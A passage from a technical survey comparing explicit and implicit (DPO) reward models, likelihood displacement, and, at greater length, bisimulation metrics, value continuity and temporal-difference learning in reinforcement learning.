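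The implicit model scores exactly 50% on these pairs throughout training, however good its representations are. Training never changes the rows for unseen tokens, so the gap between two unseen answers stays at zero, and each tie counts as half correct. The explicit model's weights turn towards the max-margin separator, the shortest weight vector that gives every training pair a gap of at least 1. After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every test pair that this separator ranks correctly. For the single pair in the first example, the separator is (1, 0), which ranks an unseen response at (1, 0) above another at (0, 2).

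The guarantee for explicit models depends on the encoder. If the encoder placed "certainly" on the same side as "no", the separator would get that comparison wrong, and an explicit model could do worse than 50%. The failure of implicit models also depends on the responses being new. Razin and colleagues mention a result by Im and Li that, under similar assumptions, implicit models can generalise well to new prompts as long as the possible responses all appear in the training data.

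### Tests with new wordings and new subjects

Razin and colleagues tested whether the theory holds when all the parameters of explicit and implicit reward models are trained. In a controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses agreed, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed, as in "My judgement: no". Across four small language models, both types ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time.

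A score of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the implicit models had learned something that favoured the wrong answers. This may be partly because the paraphrased agreements begin "My response would be", and half of the rejected training responses also begin with "My". Training lowered the probability of that opening word, which would have counted against the right answers. This supports the claim that implicit models rely on particular tokens, but other paraphrases might have given a less extreme result.

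The larger experiment used UltraFeedback, a set of general chat preferences. The researchers started from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 2,000 pairs, and repeated each run three times. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French and Spanish. Other tests covered mathematics and code, with 200 pairs in each test set. The last column tallies the outcomes of the 18 comparisons on each test, treating accuracies within one percentage point as a tie.

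| Test set | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit wins, ties, implicit wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 18, 0, 0 |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 18, 0, 0 |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 13, 3, 2 |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 16, 2, 0 |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% | 4, 0, 14 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 7, 4, 7 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0, 5, 13 |

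The explicit models were more accurate on all three reworded tests, but rewording didn't consistently hurt them less. Paraphrasing lowered their accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit models' by 6.7, while translation lowered it by 9 to 11 points, against about 3 for the implicit models. The explicit models stayed ahead because their accuracy was higher to begin with. Razin and colleagues argue that this initial lead has the same cause, since ordinary test responses also express familiar kinds of content in new words. That is plausible, but these four rows don't rule out other reasons why explicit models might be better at ranking chat responses.

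Training on mathematics gave clearer evidence. After 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, explicit and implicit models both reached about 97% on held-out problems from the same set. On RewardBench's maths problems, which Razin and colleagues class as a change in wording but not subject, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. Both types had started at the same accuracy here, so different baselines can't explain the gap.

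A head on good representations doesn't always generalise better to new subjects. After training on chat, the implicit models averaged 72.0% on mathematics and code, against 62.1% for the explicit ones. After training on mathematics, the implicit models scored 74.0% on code, against 60.4% for the explicit ones, and both types were close to chance on chat. The theory predicts that explicit models have no particular advantage when the subject changes, but not that they do worse. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. A head trained on chat may rely on directions that have little to do with whether code is correct, in which case its smoothness wouldn't help there.

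They also tested whether the gap in accuracy arises because an implicit model also generates responses, and so might struggle where producing a correct answer is harder than checking one. The test task was finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Implicit models learned to recognise correct cycles with 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the explicit models' 98.0%, yet they didn't generate a single correct one. A proof shows that an implicit model can put correct answers ahead of wrong ones by a margin of β without making a correct answer more than 2.7 times as likely as before. An answer that was very unlikely before training can therefore remain very unlikely.

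Two other differences between the types did not explain the gap. Explicit models that averaged the representations of all the response's tokens behaved much like the standard versions, as did implicit models with no reference model. A third type handled rewording about as well as the explicit models. It prompts a language model to judge whether the answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Like the implicit models, it uses token probabilities, but always of the same token, and only after its encoder has processed the whole response.

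Later evidence from *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, supports the advantage of explicit models within general preference data. Models with explicit heads judged responses better than DPO models built on the same language model. But even the strongest model picked the best of four responses only 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

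DPO can make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one while making both less likely than before, because its loss depends only on the gap between them. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and traced it to the same geometry that lets one rating change the scores of other responses.

An explicit head can behave the same way. If the chosen response is at (1, 2) and the rejected one is at (2, 4), a step of size 1 from zero weights lowers the chosen response's score by 2.5 and the rejected one's by 5. This does no harm when the model compares answers to this prompt. But a language model's probabilities must add up to 1, so if the chosen response becomes less likely, something else becomes more likely, and it may be worse than both.

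The researchers first trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of the preferred answer | Some answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes, in other spellings |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
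| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |

The first case is harmless, because the probability moved to another way of writing the same word. In the other three, it moved to answers with the opposite meaning.

To explain this, the researchers let the hidden representations change freely during training. The prompt's representation then moves towards the difference between the two answers' rows in the unembedding matrix, and each other token gains according to how well its row aligns with that difference. Suppose one direction in the matrix tracks agreement, with "Yes" at 2, "No" at −2 and "Never" at −3. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives +1, so the prompt's representation moves towards agreement. Moving it one unit raises the logit of "Yes" by 2 and lowers that of "No" by 2, though updates to the rows for "No" and "Never" partly offset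 these changes. In the earlier example with a fixed encoder, "certainly" and "never" moved together, so the encoder must learn for "Yes" to gain on other unrated answers.

For longer responses, the researchers derived a measure of risk called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the sums of the hidden representations across the chosen and rejected responses. Then

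CHES = s⁺ · s⁻ − ‖s⁺‖² = −s⁺ · (s⁺ − s⁻)

The second form is the negative of the chosen response's overlap with the difference. A high CHES score means that a training step on the pair barely raises the chosen response's log-probability, or lowers it. When the researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the chosen responses' log-probability always fell further in groups with higher CHES scores. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the dot product of their last hidden representations predicted the falls.

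The researchers used DPO to train two chat models to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of responses that each model had written, but both models became less likely to refuse. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so the training lowered one refusal relative to another, and probability moved to compliance. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a term that directly rewards the chosen responses' likelihood also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. The researchers note that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement is probably harmless in many other cases.

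*DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall in likelihood on test data and also attributed it to the similarity between chosen and rejected responses, which tend to be similar when preference data is generated in the usual ways. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass through the data kept becoming less likely in each of the next three. A modified penalty cut that share to 4.21% by pulling a response back towards its original probability more strongly as the response became less likely.

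Similarity between responses may not be the only reason that rating one changes the probability of others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of a rejected response moves probability to whatever was already most likely. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down only the last. One step of size 1 on the logits changes the probabilities to 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second token loses about half its probability even though training didn't target it, so a chosen response containing that token would become less likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) associates squeezing with rejected responses that are already easy to tell from the chosen ones, whereas displacement is worst for pairs that are similar by CHES score. Filtering out similar pairs therefore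 may not prevent squeezing.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups attribute displacement to pairs of similar responses but measure similarity differently. It also links displacement to the losses in mathematics and reasoning that earlier researchers saw after DPO, because few responses to such problems are correct and any probability a correct response loses will likely go to a wrong one. A common remedy is to add a term that rewards the chosen response's likelihood. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that the decline largely disappeared with such a term, but it had no comparison run to show whether displacement would have occurred without it.

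## Distances between states that limit differences in value

In a reward model, a response's score depends only on the prompt and the response. The state value in reinforcement learning also depends on everything that can happen afterwards, so two states can look almost the same and still differ greatly in state value. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two frames from the video game Pong that differ only in the position of the player's paddle. If the game had no randomness, the state value would be a step function of that position, because the paddle either reaches the ball in time or misses it. In Asteroids, by contrast, two frames can differ in many pixels but have the same state value, because the asteroids' colours vary at random and have no effect on play.

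A distance that limits differences in state value has to depend on the rewards in each state and on where each state leads. Appearance alone isn't enough, because the rewards can change while the pictures stay the same. If each point in Pong were worth 1,000 instead of 1, every pair of frames would look as similar as before, but the differences in state value would be a thousand times as large.

### Building the distance

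The strictest comparison is a yes-or-no test of whether two states are bisimilar. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of bisimilar states. Any sequence of actions then produces the same rewards from either state, with the same probabilities. A representation that merges only bisimilar states is therefore reward-predictive, meaning that it keeps all the information needed to predict the rewards from a sequence of actions. Bisimilarity is a stricter condition than equal state value. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a state that gives only a reward of 0.9 now has the same value as a state that gives only a reward of 1 on the next step, but the two aren't bisimilar because their immediate rewards differ.

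The test is too brittle for most uses. If an action earns 1 in one state and 1.001 in another, the two states fail it just as two completely unrelated states would. In 2004 Ferns, Panangaden and Precup replaced it with a graded distance, the bisimulation metric. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, give a weighted version:

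d(s, t) = max over actions a of [(1 − c) |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c W(P(s, a), P(t, a))]

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next states. The constant c (0 ≤ c < 1) sets how much the next states count compared with the immediate reward.

W is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If we picture each set of probabilities as piles of earth, one pile per state, W is the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other. The work of moving earth between two states is the amount moved times the distance d between them. Suppose an action leads from s to state A with probability 0.8 and to state B with probability 0.2, while from t it leads to each with probability 0.5. Turning the first arrangement into the second requires moving 0.3 from A to B. If A and B are 1 apart, W is 0.3. If they are nearly equivalent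 states 0.01 apart, W is 0.003. When s and t each have only one possible next state, W is the distance between those two next states.

The definition is circular because the distance between two states depends on the distances between the states they lead to. We can still calculate the distances by setting them all to zero and then repeatedly applying the formula to every pair of states. The error in W is at most the largest error in the current distances, and the formula multiplies W by c, so each round shrinks the largest error to at most c times its previous size. With c at 0.9, 44 rounds remove at least 99% of the error. The distances converge to the same values whatever distances we start from. These values are called the fixed point because applying the formula again leaves them unchanged.

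### The limit on state value

Ferns and colleagues proved that the bisimulation metric limits differences in optimal state value V*, the state value under the best possible policy. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) In the weighted version, if c is at least as large as the discount factor γ, then

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t) / (1 − c)

The optimal state value is therefore Lipschitz continuous with respect to this distance, with a constant of 1/(1 − c).

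To see why, suppose the limit already holds for the states that s and t lead to. For any one action, the gap in value between s and t is at most the difference in reward plus γ times the difference in the average value of the next states. Moving probability from one state to another changes that average by at most the amount moved times the distance between the two states, divided by 1 − c, so the total change is at most W/(1 − c). The gap is therefore at most |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γW/(1 − c), which is at most d(s, t)/(1 − c) because γ is no larger than c. Since this limit holds for every action, it also holds for the best action in each state. With no steps left, all state values are zero, so the limit holds. The argument then extends it to one step, then two, and so on.

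The table applies the theorem to four pairs of states, with c and γ both at 0.9.

| How the two states differ | Distance | Largest gap the theorem allows | Actual gap in optimal state value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards differ by 0.1 once, then the states merge | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One state's rewards are 0.1 higher for ever | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewards differ by 0.1 for ever, but the higher one alternates | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
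| One harmful action costs 5 points in one state and 1 in the other | 0.4 | 4 | 0 |

When the states merge after one step, W is zero, so the distance is the reward difference times 0.1. When one state's rewards stay 0.1 higher than the other's, each round multiplies the previous distance by 0.9 and adds 0.01. Starting from zero, the distance grows to 0.01, 0.019, 0.0271 and so on, approaching 0.1. In both cases the bound equals the actual difference in value, so no constant smaller than 1/(1 − c) would work in general.

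The bound is loose in the other two cases. The formula adds up the absolute differences in reward, so differences in opposite directions don't cancel as they do in the state value. It also uses the action on which the states differ most, even if the best policy would never choose it. As with a reward model's scores, two states with similar values can therefore still be far apart.

If c is smaller than γ, the simple bound can fail. With c at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, two states whose rewards differ by 0.1 at every step are still 0.1 apart. The bound limits the difference in their values to 0.2, but the actual difference is 1. In *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove a version with an extra term that covers such cases. For rewards between 0 and 1, it gives a limit of 16.2 in this example, which is uninformative because state values can differ by at most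 10. They nevertheless found that a c below γ worked surprisingly well in their experiments.

### Which distances make value functions continuous

A program that has to choose between actions may need more than a guarantee about the optimal state value. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) compares distances between states according to which functions they make continuous. A function is continuous under a distance if its outputs become as close as we like when the states are close enough.

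A useful distance lies between two extremes. At one extreme, any two different states are 1 apart. Every function is then continuous because no state has close neighbours, but we can't infer anything about one state's value from another's. At the other extreme, all states are 0 apart, so one state's value applies to all of them, but only constant functions are continuous.

| Distance between two states | What it makes continuous |
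|---|---|
| 1 for any two different states | Every function |
| 0 for every pair | Only constant functions |
| Bisimulation metric | Optimal action values |
| Bisimulation metric for one policy | That policy's action values |
| Lax bisimulation metric | Optimal state values, but not optimal action values |
| Largest gap in optimal action value | Optimal action values |
| Largest gap in action value under any policy | Every policy's action values |

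The lax bisimulation metric can match an action in one state with a different action in the other. Suppose a robot's charger is to its left in one corridor and to its right in an otherwise identical corridor. The ordinary metric compares left with left and places the two states far apart, whereas the lax metric matches left with right and gives a distance of zero. The two states do have the same optimal value, but going left is a good action in only one of them. A robot that copied action values from one corridor to the other would therefore move away from the charger.

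Grouping states whose action values are roughly equal doesn't guarantee continuity. If a group can contain states whose values differ by up to 0.1, two states in the same group are at distance zero but may have different values.

Le Lan and colleagues tested several distances on 100 randomly generated environments with 200 states and 5 actions each. They revealed the optimal values of some states and predicted the rest by copying the value of the nearest known state. The yes-or-no version of bisimulation did badly because two states almost never match exactly when rewards are random, so it left most states isolated. The lax metric did substantially better than the ordinary one at predicting optimal state values, but it failed to generalise for optimal action values, as expected from the theory. The distance based on gaps in optimal action value did particularly well for action values, but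 computing it requires those optimal values, which are normally what a program has to learn.

The ordinary bisimulation metric performed poorly overall. Le Lan and colleagues attribute this to the metric separating any two states that can be distinguished by some sequence of actions. The metric does guarantee a limit on differences in value, but a program that uses it finds few nearby states to learn from.

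### Encoders trained to match the distance

The bisimulation metric also takes a lot of computation. *MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) reports that the computation needed in practice grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of states, multiplied by the number of actions. Calculating the metric exactly requires the probability of every transition, which a program learning by trial and error doesn't know. Researchers have therefore trained encoders to produce representations that are approximately the right distances apart.

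DeepMDP, the method of Gelada and colleagues, doesn't calculate the metric. It trains the encoder together with a small model that predicts the reward and the next state's representation from the current representation and the action. Let L_R be the largest error in predicting the reward and L_P the largest error in predicting the distribution of next representations, measured by the Wasserstein distance. For policies whose values have a Lipschitz constant of K in the representation space, the action values Q of any two states satisfy

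|Q(s, a) − Q(t, a)| ≤ K ‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖ + 2(L_R + γ K L_P) / (1 − γ)

where φ is the encoder. The second term is the price of an imperfect model. Suppose γ is 0.9, K is 10 and both errors are 0.01. The second term is then 2, so even two states with identical representations could differ by 2 points in action value. If both errors are zero, states with identical representations must have identical action values under these policies.

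The constant K depends on how quickly nearby states drift apart. For the best policy in the learned model, K is at most K_R/(1 − γK_P), where K_R limits how fast rewards change with distance and K_P limits how much one step can stretch the distance between two states. With γ at 0.9, the formula applies only if each step stretches distances by less than about 11%. Environments where tiny differences soon lead to completely different outcomes can violate this condition.

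Nobody can measure the largest errors across all states of a complex environment, so Gelada and colleagues also prove a version for average errors. This version gives a much weaker guarantee for states that the policy rarely visits. With the same error sizes as before, two states that each take up 1% of the policy's time could have identical representations but values that differ by up to 200 points.

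In a simple test, a program earned rewards for running clockwise around a ring-shaped track, which it received only as a 32-by-32-pixel image. DeepMDP's two-number representations closely matched the program's position on the track. With four identical tracks, DeepMDP gave matching positions on different tracks almost the same representation. An autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its input, learned less meaningful distances even when its reproductions were almost perfect. Adding DeepMDP's prediction tasks to an existing learning program also improved its results fairly consistently across 60 Atari games.

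DeepMDP ensures that states with close representations are close under the bisimulation metric, up to the model's errors, but it can still place bisimilar states far apart. Deep Bisimulation for Control, the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains the distances directly. It draws pairs of states from the program's past experience and minimises

(‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ W₂)²

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two representations, and ‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. The rewards r₁ and r₂ come from actions the program took, so the method doesn't search over all actions as the original metric does. W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance. The method predicts next representations as Gaussian distributions, for which W₂ has a simple formula. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point out that these changes violate the conditions under which earlier researchers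 proved that a unique metric exists.

Zhang and colleagues tested Deep Bisimulation for Control on simulated robots that learn from images. A method based on reconstructing images generally did best against plain backgrounds, but Deep Bisimulation did substantially better when natural videos played behind the robot. In a driving simulator, cars trained with Deep Bisimulation travelled 179 metres on average, compared with 107 for DeepMDP and 123 for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm with no special loss for shaping distances. However, DeepMDP's crashes were milder, and the learning curves came from only three training runs per method.

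MICo, short for matching under independent couplings, avoids the search for the cheapest way to move probability. It draws a next state from each of the two states independently and averages the distance between them:

U(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)| + γ × the average of U(s′, t′)

This reduces the number of operations in an exact calculation to roughly the fourth power of the number of states, which is about a thousand times fewer for 200 states and 5 actions. A program can also estimate U from sampled experience. Castro and colleagues prove that the values of s and t under the policy being followed differ by at most U(s, t). This bound has no factor of 1/(1 − c) because the reward difference isn't multiplied by 1 − c.

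When the next states are drawn independently, a state can have a nonzero distance from itself. Suppose a state leads to a win or a loss with equal probability, and the win earns 1 point before the game ends. Two independent draws from this state give different results half the time, so with γ at 0.9 its distance from itself is 0.45. An ordinary distance from a representation to itself is zero, so the method stores these self-distances in the lengths of the vectors and the remaining distance in the angle between them.

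The angle alone doesn't preserve the guarantee. Castro and colleagues give an example in which one state gives a reward of 1 per step and has an even chance of moving to a state that never gives any reward. The two states' values differ by about 1.8, but the distance between them is only 1.29 after subtracting the self-distances. In random environments the reduced distance exceeded the value gap on average, though it may have been smaller than the gap for some pairs. Adding MICo to a range of learning programs improved their overall results on 60 Atari games. On 12 robot-control tasks, SAC combined with MICo performed best, and replacing the original loss in Deep Bisimulation for Control with MICo's raised that method's performance to the level of plain SAC.

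Agarwal, Machado and colleagues proposed policy similarity embeddings in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The distance they use compares the best policy's actions, now and in the states that follow, instead of rewards. This helps when a program should act the same way in surroundings that look different, but the distance no longer limits how much two states can differ in value. If the best policy is to walk right along two corridors, one with a reward of 1 at the end and the other with a reward of 100, the two starting points are at distance zero even though one is worth a hundred times as much.

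### New rewards and new policies

A bisimulation metric depends on the reward, so its distances can be wrong for a new task. Suppose a robot earns rewards only for walking, and two states differ only in the colour of a box beside it. Their distance is zero, and an encoder that matches the metric exactly gives them the same representation. If a new task rewards the robot for picking up red boxes, no head on that encoder can give the two states different values, however many examples it is trained on.

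Zhang and colleagues prove that such a representation retains information about everything that causally affects the original reward. It can therefore be reused for a new task whose reward depends only on some or all of those factors. In their experiments, an encoder trained on walking also worked for standing and running. They note that it would not work for picking up objects, because it would not encode them.

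The metric can also fail to limit differences in value under a policy other than the optimal one. Suppose two states each offer one action that leads to a reward of 1 at every step and another that leads to no reward. The states are bisimilar, so their distance is zero and their optimal values are equal. But if a policy takes the rewarded action in one state and the unrewarded action in the other, then with γ = 0.9 their values under that policy are 10 and 0. Versions of the metric defined for a single policy avoid this problem, but their distances change whenever the policy does. Deep Bisimulation for Control and MICo both use such versions while the policy is still learning, so the distances the encoder has to match keep changing.

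### Collapse under sparse rewards

A distance based on the current policy is least informative when that policy earns nothing. Every state then has the same reward and value under that policy, so setting every distance to zero satisfies the formula. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong call the result embedding collapse, in which the encoder gives all states the same representation. The distances are correct for the current policy, but they remove the information that a better policy would need. The program can't tell states apart until it finds a reward, so it may never find one.

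They also show how sparse rewards shrink distances before they collapse completely. If transitions are deterministic, the average distance between states equals the average difference in reward times the weight on rewards, divided by one minus the weight on next states. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the two averages are equal. If a program then receives 1 point in one of every thousand states it visits and nothing elsewhere, the average distance is about 0.002, although two states could be as much as 1 apart. The original metric is less vulnerable because it accounts for every available action, including those the policy never takes.

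DeepMDP has a similar problem early in training. An encoder that maps every state to zeros makes the next representation perfectly predictable, so one of the two losses falls to zero. The error in predicting rewards eventually pushes the encoder away from this solution, but Gelada and colleagues found that training could remain stuck near it for a long time, and that it was harder to escape in complex games.

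Representations can also grow without limit. If the learned model predicts next states that are further apart than any real ones, the target distances increase, the encoder spreads the representations out, and the next predictions can be even further apart. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevent this by capping the length of every representation at half the largest distance the rewards allow. To counter collapse, they give the program extra rewards for reaching states it predicted badly, and train the encoder to retain enough information to identify which action led from one state to the next.

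They tested these changes on a task in which a program balances a pole on a cart, after shrinking the range of angles that earned a reward to 1% of its usual size. Deep Bisimulation for Control failed as its representations grew uncontrollably, while SAC solved the task. When the researchers added random numbers to the observations, SAC failed too, but a version of the bisimulation method with the length cap and extra rewards succeeded. On another task with rare rewards, driving an underpowered car up a hill, every method without the extra rewards scored close to zero. Adding only the extra rewards to the original bisimulation method was not enough, because it remained unstable without the cap.

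### How much the distance contributes

Most of these methods combine the distance with other training tasks, so better results don't show that the distance was responsible. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares five of these methods with SAC and DeepMDP, which have no explicit distance loss. It covers 370 combinations of task and distraction, using both images and direct measurements of a robot's state. It measures total reward and how well each encoder filters out irrelevant information.

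The exact bisimulation metric filters out such noise if the noise changes independently of the program's actions and never affects the reward. Two observations of the same underlying state are then at distance zero, whatever the background. MICo generally lacks this property unless both the policy and the environment are deterministic, because randomness adds to its distances. The learned versions are approximations, so we can't tell from the theory alone how well they work.

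In the experiments, SAC and DeepMDP performed surprisingly well. SimSR performed best on direct measurements with random noise, and RAP performed best on images. But Luo and colleagues traced most of SimSR's success to two features other than its distance loss: predicting the next representation and scaling all representations to the same length. When they trained encoders with the distance loss alone, the loss helped only marginally to filter out noise.

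The strength of the evidence from earlier successes also depends on which distractions were used. Greyscale background videos, a common test in this field, added little difficulty in the new comparison. Random noise on every pixel remained hard, as did mixing the robot's measurements with noise through a random projection, which spreads the relevant information across all the encoder's inputs.

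## Neighbouring states whose values differ sharply

States that are close together on a map can have very different values. Suppose a corridor of 20 cells folds back on itself, with a thin wall between its two halves and a goal worth 1 just beyond one end. If we number the cells by their distance in steps from the goal, cell 1 is next to the goal and cell 20 is at the dead end, directly across the wall from cell 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward only on reaching the goal, cell k has an optimal state value of 0.9ᵏ⁻¹.

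| Cells facing each other across the wall | State values | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 20 | 1 and 0.135 | 0.865 |
| 2 and 19 | 0.9 and 0.150 | 0.750 |
| 5 and 16 | 0.656 and 0.206 | 0.450 |
| 9 and 12 | 0.430 and 0.314 | 0.117 |

Along the corridor, the value changes by at most 0.1 from one cell to the next. If a program learns values as a function of map position and limits the slope to 0.1 per cell, it can fit every step along the corridor, but its values for cells 1 and 20 can differ by at most 0.1. The correct values differ by 0.865, so the errors for the two cells add up to at least 0.765, and at least one error is more than 0.38, however much data the program has. A limit of 0.865 per cell would allow the right values at the wall, but it would also allow neighbouring cells in the open corridor to differ by that much, so the program could infer little about one cell's value from its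 neighbour's.

### Cliffs and thresholds

Values can also jump where there is no wall. Suppose a car is 20 metres from the edge of a cliff and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It stops 20 centimetres short of the edge if it starts braking at 17.8 metres per second, but goes over if it starts at 18. The value of braking therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant as a function of speed. If the grip of the tyres varied at random, the jump would become a steep slope, because the probability of going over would rise gradually with speed.

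On a path along the edge of a cliff, state values may hardly change from one point to the next, but action values differ sharply because a step forward is safe and a step over the edge is fatal. A program that gives similar values to similar directions of movement could underestimate the danger of drifting towards the edge.

Neighbouring states can have similar rewards but very different values, because small differences between states can grow with every step. Suppose a state is a number between 0 and 1, the reward equals the state, and each step doubles any state below 0.5. A program that starts at 0 stays there and earns nothing, while one that starts at 0.001 reaches 0.512 after nine steps. Their immediate rewards differ by only 0.001, but with a discount factor of 0.9, the first ten rewards alone make the state values differ by 0.445.

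Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, studied a similar problem. The state was again a number between 0 and 1, and the reward equalled that number. Each of two actions moved the program to a new state according to a random zigzag function with ten turning points. The optimal value function was much more complicated than either the reward or the zigzags.

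In a variant with a smooth wave as the reward, the value function was split into components of different frequencies. High-frequency components rise and fall many times across the range of states. As the program's lookahead grew, these components made up more of the value function, so the values of nearby states became less correlated. Raising the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.99 had a similar effect.

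### How an error at the wall spreads

A network can learn state values by Monte Carlo regression, which trains it on the total discounted reward the program received after each state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead updates the estimate v(s) after each step, moving it towards r + γv(s′), where r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state. The network's estimate for one state thus becomes part of the training target for the state before it, which is called bootstrapping.

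Suppose the network fits a value between those on either side of the wall and keeps cell 20 at 0.5 instead of 0.135. If the program values each cell by its better move, cell 19 gets 0.45, because walking to the dead end looks three times as good as walking to the goal. Cell 18 then gets 0.405. The false values exceed the true ones as far as cell 14, so the program would walk away from the goal in cells 14 to 19. Monte Carlo regression could make the same mistake at cell 20, but the mistake wouldn't affect its targets for the other cells.

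Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) call this leakage propagation in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*. They tested it on maps measuring 400 by 300 units, where a program took 20-unit steps in random directions and couldn't cross walls. Reaching a circular zone with a radius of 10 units earned a reward of 30, and the discount factor was 0.99. They trained a network on 100 trajectories of up to 2,000 steps from random starting points. The network received only the program's coordinates and had to estimate each position's value under this random policy. For comparison, they calculated nearly exact values by averaging over 1,000 simulated trajectories from each point of a grid.

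One map had two separate rooms with a reward zone only in the lower one, so every state in the upper room had a value of zero. The errors from Monte Carlo regression stayed close to the wall, but with TD learning the network overestimated values across the upper room. It also seemed to underestimate values in the lower room, so each room's values may have affected the estimates in the other. On an S-shaped map, values from across two walls raised the estimates in a middle corridor whose true value was close to zero.

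Penedones and colleagues also proved that such a leak must occur in a simple chain of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The program moves one state up with probability p, which is below 0.5, and otherwise one state down. From state 0 it always moves up. No state gives a reward, so every true value is zero. But the network wrongly fixes the value of state 0 at α, as if value had leaked in through a wall there. TD learning then settles on

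v(s) = α ρˢ, where ρ = [1 − √(1 − 4p(1 − p)γ²)] / (2pγ)

The table shows how much of the error remains when p is 0.4.

| Discount factor | Error one state away | Error ten states away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% of α | 0.001% of α |
| 0.9 | 73% of α | 4.5% of α |
| 0.99 | 96% of α | 64% of α |

The network could have represented zero exactly in every state except state 0, so the errors elsewhere come entirely from TD learning. A result by Ollivier helps to explain them. When a policy makes each transition as often as its reverse, as in this chain, TD learning minimises a weighted sum of two penalties. The penalty for the size of the errors has weight 1 − γ, and the penalty for differences in error between consecutive states has weight γ. With γ at 0.99, the second penalty has 99 times the weight of the first. A similar error across a whole region therefore adds less to the sum than an error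 that disappears within one step.

Earlier work by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that TD learning's final error can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the best achievable error, or 100 times when γ is 0.99. They also mentioned a tighter bound, 1/√(1 − γ²), which is about 7 for the same γ. Penedones and colleagues point out that these bounds can't be used to predict when a leak will occur. One way to reduce bootstrapping is to add up several actual rewards before using an estimate. But giving up bootstrapping can mean needing more data, since TD learning often needs less than Monte Carlo regression when each state has its own entry in a table.

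### Measuring distance by travel time

Cells 1 and 20 are next to each other on the map, but moving between them takes 19 steps. If the program measures distance in steps, a function with a slope limit of 0.1 can fit the value of every cell in the corridor exactly. A bisimulation metric would also separate the two cells, but it depends on the rewards, whereas the number of steps depends only on how the program can move.

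In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed the successor representation, which describes a state by the states a program can expect to visit from it. Each state gets a list of the expected number of visits to every state, including itself, with later visits counting for less. If the program always walks to the goal, the list for cell 20 has 1 for itself, 0.9 for cell 19, 0.81 for cell 18 and so on, down to 0.135 for cell 1. The lists for cells 20 and 19 have a cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.06 for cells 20 and 1.

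A linear head can calculate state values exactly from this representation by multiplying each entry by the reward in that state and summing. In the corridor, we can assign the goal's reward to cell 1, because every step from there reaches the goal. The head then needs only a weight of 1 on the entry for cell 1, and it returns 1 for cell 1 and 0.135 for cell 20. If the reward moves but the policy stays the same, the program can keep the representation and change only the weights. If the policy changes, the expected visits change too, so the program has to relearn the representation.

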